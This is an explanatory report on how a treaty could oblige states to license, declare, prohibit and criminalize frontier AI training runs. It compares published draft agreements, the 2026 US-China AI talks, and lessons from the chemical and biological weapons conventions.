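# Treaty duties on states to license, declare and restrict frontier AI development

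## How a treaty between states can bind private AI developers

In a treaty on frontier AI development, governments would promise one another to control who may do the most advanced AI work in their countries and on what conditions, and to share specified information about that work. No such treaty exists, though several groups have published drafts and some AI companies have themselves called for slower development. Because states sign treaties but private companies do most of the training, a treaty's duties would reach the people who run a data centre only through national law.

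### Models, training runs and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that uses them to turn an input (a question, a picture, some code) into an output. In a training run, the developer starts with random values for these numbers, feeds in large amounts of text and other data, and has computers adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's outputs. Training also includes later rounds, in which a developer trains an existing model further (e.g. to write software on its own). A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains models at or near the highest existing level of capability.

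Compute is the computing power needed to develop AI. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The abbreviations look nearly identical, and a treaty draft that confuses them would regulate the wrong quantity. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. In practice, long training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that speed.

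Take an imaginary company, Tarn, that plans to train a model for 120 days on chips with the combined speed of 500,000 H100s, or 500,000 H100-equivalents. The size of the run is

500,000 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) × (10.4 million seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

If Tarn used actual H100s, the chips and their cooling would draw roughly 700 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized power station. The chips would cost more than ten billion dollars.

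Regulating frontier AI training by treaty is conceivable because of the resources each run requires. Few organisations can pay for one. The data centre needs a grid connection and planning permission, and satellites can see it. The chips come through a narrow supply chain, in which Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced ones on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Governments already regulate access to these chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, because developers can use chips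 remotely.

A finished model is much harder to control. Its weights fit on a few disks, and anyone who has them can copy them. So the duties that matter most for a treaty apply before and during training, when the activity is still large and stays in one place. (How well the size of a run tracks the danger of the resulting model is a separate and disputed matter, which bears on where to set thresholds.)

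### From treaty to company

A state that agrees to be bound by a treaty in force becomes a State party, and it owes its treaty duties to the other parties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the rules on treaties, requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith and bars them from using their national law as an excuse for not doing so. It also confirms that a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party state without that state's consent. These duties fall on states rather than companies, so the State party passes an implementing law, meaning the statute and regulations that turn the treaty duty into rules for companies and people. That law empowers a national authority to issue licences and collect information. The authority deals with both the company and the treaty body, the international organisation that receives reports and sends inspectors.

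Most treaty duties have no effect on a company until the state passes a law to implement them, partly for constitutional reasons. In the United Kingdom, a ratified treaty does not change anyone's legal duties until Parliament legislates. In the United States, some treaties operate directly as domestic law, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that US courts cannot enforce others until Congress acts, even though those treaties bind the country internationally. The Dutch constitution is more permissive and lets treaty provisions bind people directly if their content is suitable.

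The Dutch rule would probably make little difference to AI duties, because a clause under which "each State party shall require a licence" is an instruction to a legislature. It does not specify where a company should apply, what it should submit or how it can appeal. The requirements for criminal punishment are stricter still, since courts in most legal systems can punish an act only if the law had already defined the offence and its penalty.

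Suppose the treaty enters into force in January and Tarn's home state takes 18 months to pass its law. Tarn could complete its 120-day run four times in that period without breaking any law, though the state might well be in breach of its duties to the other parties. A drafter can shorten this delay by setting a deadline for the national law, or avoid it by making the law a condition of joining.

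A second problem, even where the law is in place, is that international law does not treat an ordinary private company's acts as the acts of its state. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. So if Tarn trains in secret, whether its home state has broken the treaty depends on the treaty's wording.

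Deep-seabed mining offers a close parallel, because private contractors do the work there under state sponsorship. The law of the sea gives a sponsoring state a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor complies. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read those words as a duty of due diligence. The state must have adequate laws and administrative measures and must apply them, but it does not guarantee that the contractor will comply in every case. Drafters who want a guarantee should therefore state it explicitly rather than rely on the word "ensure". Few states are likely to give one, since it would make them answerable for violations they had honestly tried to prevent.

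The treaty must also specify which state owes the duty. If Tarn has its headquarters in one country and its data centre in another, the first can regulate it as a national company and the second as a business on its territory. If the treaty relied on territory alone, it would no longer cover Tarn once the company built in a state outside the treaty. A treaty that uses both nationality and territory will sometimes put two national authorities in charge of the same training run, so it needs a rule for which one issues the licence.

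### To prohibit, to license, to declare, to criminalize

"Regulating" or "controlling" large training runs involves at least four duties, though proposals often describe it as a single act. A state can perform any one of these duties while neglecting the rest. The clauses below are illustrations.

| Duty | A clause might read | The state breaks the treaty if | The company breaks national law if |
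|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Each State party shall prevent training runs above the ceiling | it permits such a run, or makes no serious effort to stop one | it carries out the run, whatever permits it holds |
| License | Each State party shall require a licence before a covered run starts | it lets covered runs start without a licence | it starts without a licence or ignores the conditions |
| Declare | Each State party shall report covered runs and facilities to the treaty body | its report is late, false or incomplete | it withholds the facts that the national authority needs for the report |
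| Criminalize | Each State party shall make prohibited and unlicensed runs a criminal offence | its law lacks the offence, or nobody enforces it | a person in the company commits the offence with the intent that the law specifies |

Suppose Tarn's home state is party to a treaty that bans training runs above 10^28 FLOP and requires a licence for those above 10^26 FLOP (both figures are invented). Tarn plans to use 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of the ceiling, so the ban does not apply. It would apply if Tarn later added enough rounds of training to bring the total above 10^28 FLOP and the treaty counted the rounds together. The national authority could not then license the project, because the ban would leave it no discretion.

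Tarn's plan needs a licence. Tarn applies before training starts and describes its security, its tests and what it expects the model to be able to do. The authority may refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. For example, it could require Tarn to stop halfway through training and test the model for dangerous abilities, and withdraw the licence if Tarn skips the test. A duty to license does not by itself limit development, because a state could satisfy it by licensing every applicant. A treaty meant to restrain development therefore has to address the grounds for refusal.

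The state is responsible for making the declaration. Tarn tells the national authority where the chips are, how many it will use and when the run begins, and the government passes the information the treaty requires to the treaty body. If an official leaves the data centre off the list, the state rather than Tarn is in breach of the treaty. Other governments learn of the run through the declaration and can perhaps object to it or ask for an inspection. But a declaration does not amount to approval, and they cannot stop the run unless the treaty separately gives them that power.

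Suppose that Tarn's managers dislike the conditions and start the run without a licence. Under the licensing law alone, the company might face a fine, but a fine of ten million dollars would be less than a thousandth of what it paid for its chips. If the treaty also requires states to make unlicensed runs a crime, the managers themselves can be prosecuted, and possibly extradited if they leave the country. However, prosecutors must prove each element of the offence to the criminal standard, usually including what the managers knew. A vague definition that an expert regulator could apply may well fail in a criminal court.

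### What international agreements require so far

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can also join the convention. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, assess and reduce risks, provide remedies to people whom AI systems harm, set up oversight, and report periodically to a conference of the parties.

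The convention does not require licensing, declaration of training runs or the creation of criminal offences. Each party can choose between applying the convention's obligations to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Research and development on systems not yet available for use mostly fall outside its scope, which would exclude most of what Tarn does during its 120 days. The closest it comes to a restriction is requiring each party to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban.

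The UN processes place lighter demands on states, and none of them creates a duty to license AI developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel writes an annual summary of the evidence, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Neither body can impose duties on states. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, is a set of non-binding political commitments. A separate group of government experts in Geneva works on how armed forces use autonomous weapons, not on who may train a model.

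### The United States and China

A treaty without the United States and China would not cover most frontier developers. The two governments held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, called this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

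The next attempt grew out of trade talks. Officials discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 24 September, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The Washington summit between Trump and Xi that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). A day later, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

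*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one has "in November 2026". Neither requires companies to do anything or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither the channel's staffing nor what would follow an alert had been made public by 17 November.

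Some on the Chinese side wanted the November AI dialogue to fill these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, proposed a shared system for grading risks and firm rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Such rules would come close to a duty to declare, but for incidents rather than training runs.

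The known results from November are more limited. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented as a rejection of global rules. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne is the best evidence of a result, but it relies solely on the American side's account. The Chinese account mentions neither this agreement nor a session of the dialogue. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge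 of military AI* (2026) observed that more than a week later neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session, and it is unclear whether they meant the Shenzhen conversation to count as one. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the AI dialogue should discuss next", Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would reach companies directly.

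## What the published draft agreements would oblige states to do

Researchers and campaigners have drafted agreements that would limit what a company may train. Nothing that Washington and Beijing announced in the autumn of 2026 does this. The drafts range from an outline of new institutions to fifteen articles with commentary, and they differ most on who should decide whether an individual training run may go ahead. In some, an international body decides, while in others it only checks that each state has a proper system for deciding.

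### The main proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most start from a compute threshold. The lowest figure, 10^21 FLOP, is in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains the text of a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. The States parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the figure. A single server with eight H100s would reach 10^21 FLOP in under four days, so the cap would apply to university departments and small firms as well as frontier developers, and the national authority would have to police individual servers. This is the design's main weakness, though a low cap leaves a margin for better training methods.

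The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's leaders argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The agreement defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it, the agreement would ban all runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as applying the approach of the nuclear non-proliferation agreements to a new technology. The book's website carries an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft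 of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow development above the threshold to continue. Auditors would examine the developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory, to which two of the three authors belong, cites loss of human control as one such risk in its announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

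Other designs leave decisions about each company to its own government. Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify jurisdictions whose regulation of civilian AI meets common standards. Each state would regulate its own companies, and the organisation would not need to see any company's code. But certification assesses how a regulator works in general, so it might not reveal that the regulator had approved a dangerous training run. The scheme excludes military projects.

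In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also begins with national rules, such as risk assessments, advance approval, reports on data centre use and checks before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise and monitor these rules. Belfield also explores a frontier AI partnership between the United States and its allies. If states adopted both ideas, China might see little reason to open its data centres to an agency whose leading members were building frontier AI together without China.

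Martin and Kelly (2026) make the newest contribution, in two parts. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The model depends on the game theory being right, because a government that expected to gain from winning the race would have reason to evade even good audits.

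| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides on a company's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above a cap of 10^21 FLOP | The States parties together, through the cap that they review each year |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training above 10^24 FLOP (banned) and above 10^22 FLOP (supervised) | US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a compute threshold without audits | A network of AI safety institutes, which can order a pause |
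| Trager and co-authors | Civilian AI development in states that regulate it poorly | The national regulator, once an international body has certified the state |
| Belfield | Frontier development without approval | The national regulator, which an international agency monitors |

### Which duties the verbs create

The MIRI agreement contains a ban, a duty to declare and a system of international permission, but it does not require states to pass a licensing law. Under Article IV, each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the ceiling and must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry it out. Under Article I, each party also "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. A state could meet these duties by passing a criminal statute or seizing the chips. If the government owned every large data centre, it might only need to instruct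 the managers.

These verbs may create only a duty of effort, as "ensure" does in deep-seabed mining. A government has arguably not permitted a run that Tarn hid from a competent regulator. Even "prevents" may require only effort, since the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, not to succeed.

A duty to "enact a licensing law" would be easier to check, since other governments can read the statute, but it involves far more detail, which each state would have to work out for itself if the treaty didn't specify it. The national regulation proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, for example, would require applicants to submit plans for managing risks, including procedures for shutting a system down. Data centres and cloud providers would need a separate compute licence above 10^17 FLOP per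 second (about 100 H100s at full speed) and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Firms that build applications on a licensed model would need another licence, for which they would declare the purpose and the sector.

The MIRI text requires legislation on research. Article VIII restricts work that would let developers get around the compute ceiling, such as more efficient training methods or better AI chips. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency that can penalise people who do such research, and to change its statutes where necessary. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but they need not be criminal. No matching clause covers training, so a manager who starts a forbidden run using only familiar methods may fall outside the one article that requires penalties. This looks like an oversight, and a drafter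 could fix it by extending the clause to Articles IV and V, which cover training and chips.

A smaller problem is that Scher and colleagues changed many clauses from "shall" to the present tense, so that a party "does not develop" superintelligence. The book version uses "shall" throughout, as treaties usually do. Diplomats often choose softer verbs to signal that a text is political rather than binding, so a government reusing the Scher articles would be wise to restore "shall".

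The two MIRI texts set the same ceilings but differ on who controls them.

| Provision | Agreement of November 2025 | Book version |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A US and a Chinese inspector, both on site, approve in writing | The treaty body approves; 30 days without an answer counts as approval, unless it asks for more time |
| Declared before the run | Training code, training data and expected FLOP | Training code and expected FLOP, with supervised access to the data |
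| Who receives the declaration | The treaty body, which passes it to the United States and China | The treaty body alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Exemptions for activities judged safe | The treaty body, unless the United States or China objects | Two thirds of a 15-member council |
| Urgent changes to thresholds | Lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve | Lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves |
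| General policy | The United States and China by consensus | A conference of all parties, with one vote each |

### An Executive Council of two

The November 2025 draft agreement gives political control to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. They can admit other states later or invite them to discussions. The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the treaty's Coalition Technical Body. The Council appoints a Director-General for a four-year term and can recall them. The Director-General runs the technical body and proposes changes to definitions and thresholds. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without the United States and China, and that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster.

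The Director-General can act alone when delay would pose a security risk. If someone discovered a training method that cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, the Director-General could lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP the same day, and every State party would have to enforce the new limit at once. A company halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to stop. The old ceiling would return after 30 days unless both governments had approved the change, so either could end it by not responding.

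An implementing law has to be able to follow such changes. If Tarn's home state writes 10^24 FLOP into its statute, the national authority has no legal basis for enforcing a lower figure until the legislature amends it, by which time the urgent change may have lapsed. The statute could instead refer to whatever figure the treaty body has in force. Some constitutions limit such references, particularly where breaking the rule is a crime.

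Permanent amendments are a harder problem for the other parties, because they take effect once the Council agrees and those parties may only make recommendations. Japan or France could acquire duties that its parliament never voted on. A treaty may lawfully provide for this, but I expect most parliaments to resist it. Companies in these countries would also have to disclose training code and data to a technical body that withholds nothing from the US or Chinese government.

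The veto also weakens control over the two leading states. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council, so the United States could block inspections of American sites and China could block inspections of Chinese ones. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other would then have to act alone, relying on its own intelligence, which the text protects from interference, and on Article XII, "Protective Actions". That article lets a party respond to credible evidence of superintelligence development with sabotage or military force as a last resort. The Council reviews such an action afterwards, again by consensus.

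The book version of the treaty instead has a council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats, and a majority can approve an inspection. The other members could outvote both the United States and China, which makes the council a better check on them but would probably make them less willing to sign the treaty.

### A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP under two texts

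Suppose Tarn plans a smaller model than before, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training would take about 72 days on 20,000 H100s running at the usual 40% of full speed.

Under the MIRI agreement, Tarn's planned run is 50 times the ceiling, so its home state must prevent it, and no licence is available. The technical body can exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but a general-purpose model would be unlikely to qualify. Tarn could cut the run to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the original size, and its government would then declare it to the technical body before it began. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and either of them could refuse. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

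If Tarn started the full run anyway, its government would have to halt and report it. If the government failed to do so, other states could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the data centre, because the agreement treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever Tarn intended.

Whether the Conditional Treaty would cover Tarn's run depends on the threshold that negotiators choose. Scholefield and colleagues list 10^25 FLOP, from the EU's AI Act, and 10^26, from the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, since revoked. The run would be subject to the treaty's audits at 10^25 but not at 10^26.

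If the threshold is 10^25 and tests halfway through the run show the model answering difficult questions about dangerous pathogens, the safety institutes must decide whether the risk is unacceptable with 36 days of training left. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the institutes' evidence would be weak. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result, and Britain's AI safety institute has warned that such evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, but that could easily take longer than Tarn's training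 run.

The outcome would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that the model is dangerous, Tarn will probably finish training before they can. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, and under that rule the run would stay paused. A drafter of a conditional treaty should write the burden of proof into the text, because the word "unacceptable" does not specify who bears it.

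The design also needs a competent institute in every major AI country. China has several ministries and technical networks with a stake in the matter, but Asia Society pointed out in mid-2026 that it has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

### How long the duties would last

A ban on large training runs could stay in force long after its purpose had been met, or end too early. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once its aim has been met. They mainly regulate how a state may leave when the aim has not been met.

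Finke compared several conditions for relaxing a compute limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to the danger, and developers could spend the last years preparing for the limit to end. Requiring a period without AI accidents would give someone who wanted the limit to continue a reason to cause one. Progress in safety research would track the danger best, but experts do not agree on how much is enough, and governments may not accept an expert council's verdict.

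The recommendation is to set the restrictions now and the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose these conditions. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

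Scher and colleagues chose an unlimited term, with a review conference every three years, and expect the halt may last decades. In their commentary, they suggest restrictions could ease once alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has a several-year record of success and experts agree that its methods work. The articles don't include these conditions, and even if they did, a government that preferred the ban could always dispute that experts agreed.

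The two approaches differ most when governments are deadlocked. MIRI's text keeps the ban in place, because either Council member can veto a higher ceiling. Under Finke's text, the ban eventually expires unless governments agree to extend it, so a state that wanted to resume training would only have to refuse an extension and wait.

A fixed compute limit becomes less strict every year as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP achieved at the start. MIRI's research ban is meant to stop these improvements, but under a treaty with only a compute limit, states would have to lower the limit regularly to keep it equally strict.

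Both drafts allow a state to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula taken from nuclear arms control. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a non-party obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be released by the time the rival was ready. This notice period is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of the 86 examined in an earlier study. If no non-party could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

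MIRI's draft guards more against a member that leaves in order to race. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or have them permanently disabled. If Tarn's home state gave notice on 1 January, Finke's rule would allow Tarn to begin its original run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP on 1 May and finish 120 days later, at the end of August. Under MIRI's rule, the state would still be bound in August, and by the following January it should have no suitable chips left.

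The United States and China seem unlikely to hand over their chips if they withdrew from the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger mechanisms that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

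Even without the exit clause, states could leave or end the treaty in some circumstances. As Finke notes, the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw from a treaty without such a clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The parties can also end the treaty if they all consent. In rare cases, a state can invoke a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, and it might argue that such a change had occurred if a non-party suddenly approached the frontier.

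### Costs and political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting the industry and financial markets, exposing secrets to inspectors and giving governments powers that an authoritarian could abuse. They also write that the United States would give up its lead. I am not sure that it would, at least at first, because existing models would stay in use and the country with the better ones when the treaty took effect would keep them. Finke estimates that the United States was about seven months ahead of China in 2026.

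This matters for China's willingness to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten measures to slow Chinese development. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Beijing is sceptical of arms control and would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as a form of it. The article notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both sides.

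MIRI's draft also rests on a technical assumption from August 2025 that anyone adapting it at the end of 2026 would need to recheck. Its drafters wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence, so the draft lets data centres keep running those models and concentrates on preventing new training. They warned that if models could automate much of AI development, the treaty would also have to control their use, which is much harder to verify.

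Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their draft agreement did not exist, and they repeated this when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They asked for the technical and governance tools to pace automated AI development, but not for a treaty.

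Specialists on the US-China talks mostly expect less than the draft agreements would require. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, with no negotiated limits. Asia Society thought a single bilateral treaty unlikely and predicted a looser set of technical and political channels over one to two years.

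MIRI's staged plan allows for a slow start of this kind. It begins with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. In the second stage, the two governments open secure channels between senior AI officials and notify each other of major training runs in advance. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles those secure channels, but neither government has publicly offered advance notice of training runs.

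## What weapons conventions show about duties to pass national laws

An AI treaty would apply to companies only through national laws that its parties would still have to pass, and most published drafts leave the content of those laws open. Governments have made comparable promises about weapons for half a century, and many have been slow to keep them. The best documented case is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and controls parts of the civilian chemical industry. In March 2026, almost 29 years after the convention entered into force, 62 of its 193 States parties had not reported a complete implementing law.

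### Three duties to legislate

The oldest and loosest of these duties is in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings in Geneva, quotes Article IV, under which each party must "take any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons. The article does not mention a statute, a penalty or a government office. A government that considers its existing public health law sufficient can do nothing more, because the BWC has no treaty body with the power to reject that judgment. In 1991 the parties agreed to list their relevant laws on a yearly form, but many do not submit it. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with national implementation as one of its seven topics. CBW Events listed the group's ninth session for August 2026.

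Article VII of the CWC sets out in much more detail what national law must contain. A State party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the convention forbids states to do, and must back the ban with criminal law that also covers its nationals abroad. It must name a national authority to deal with other governments and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's treaty body in The Hague. It must also inform the OPCW of the measures it takes. Article VI requires controls on ordinary chemical business too, so a criminal ban alone is not enough. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide by VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws, explains that states must regulate toxic chemicals so that people make, trade and use them only for peaceful purposes.

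In 2004, the UN Security Council required states to pass national laws without negotiating a treaty. It adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made the resolution binding on every UN member without signature or ratification. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also secure related materials and control exports. The resolution doesn't define "appropriate" or "effective". A similar resolution on AI could in principle bind states that refused to join a treaty, although any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) could veto it.

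| | BWC, Article IV | CWC, Article VII | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states must adopt | "Any necessary measures" | Prohibitions with criminal penalties, which also cover nationals abroad | "Appropriate effective laws", plus controls on materials and exports |
| National authority | No requirement | Required | No requirement |
| Deadline for the law | None | None | None, but a first report was due within six months |
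| Who checks | Nobody | OPCW staff, mainly from what states report | A Security Council committee, which records measures but does not rule on compliance |
| Latest official count of states | None | 131 complete, 36 partial, 26 with no reported law (March 2026) | No count of complete and partial laws; about 185 of 193 had reported at least once by 2022 |

The Resolution 1540 figure shows only how many states have submitted a report. The committee keeps a table for each state with several hundred entries, one for each kind of measure, and a state can be among the 185 even if most of its table is empty. The committee attaches a notice that the tables are not a tool for measuring compliance. The resolution gave states six months to submit a first report, and 176 had done so by the committee's 2016 review, twelve years after the resolution.

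### How the OPCW counts laws

The CWC figures in the table come from OPCW (2026), a note to its Executive Council dated 5 March. The third group contains both states that have told the OPCW they have no law and states that have told it nothing.

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) sets out the "initial measures" that a national law must include to count as complete. The law must define the convention's terms, control the listed chemicals and require reports on their import and export. It must contain the prohibitions, attach penalties to them and apply them to nationals abroad. The state also needs a national authority and a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations. This is the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants it must declare. Countries with such plants need further measures, including a licensing system for facilities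 that produce the most dangerous chemicals. In July 2025, 114 states reported full rules for such licensing, up from 93 in 2013.

Almost all of this is based on self-reporting. Every year the OPCW asks each government to fill in a form. In 2025, 136 replied, the second-highest number ever, but only nine of the 27 states then in the lowest group did. A government that does not reply generally keeps its old status. Kiribati and Niue, for example, count as having complete laws based on updates from 2010.

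Some of the older figures cannot be right. For 2013 the OPCW reports that 107 states had all the initial measures but only 95 had a legal basis for regulations, which is one of those measures. The number with full rules for industry's first declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. Some states had probably overstated their rules until they were asked better questions, since it is hard to believe that 18 countries repealed them. An AI treaty body that relied on forms filled in by states would probably have the same problem in its early years, when accurate figures would matter most.

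States also find it easier to enact bans and penalties than reporting rules. In 2025, 153 states had fully enacted the convention's basic prohibitions and 150 had penalties for breaking them, but only 133 had complete rules for reporting trade in chemicals on its second list. Parliament can pass a ban in one vote, while a reporting system needs forms, officials to read them, and companies that know it exists. For AI, this suggests that bans on very large training runs would appear in national law well before working systems for licensing and declaration.

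The record is worse for changes made after a law has passed. In November 2019 the parties changed the list of the most dangerous chemicals, and the change took effect for all of them on 7 June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm the change in the national law of only 82 states, or 43%. Another 12 were working on amendments. In the Western group, whose laws are mostly complete, 21 of 29 states had made the change. Much depends on how the law is drafted. A statute that refers to the convention's list can follow it automatically, while one that reprints the list needs an amendment each time.

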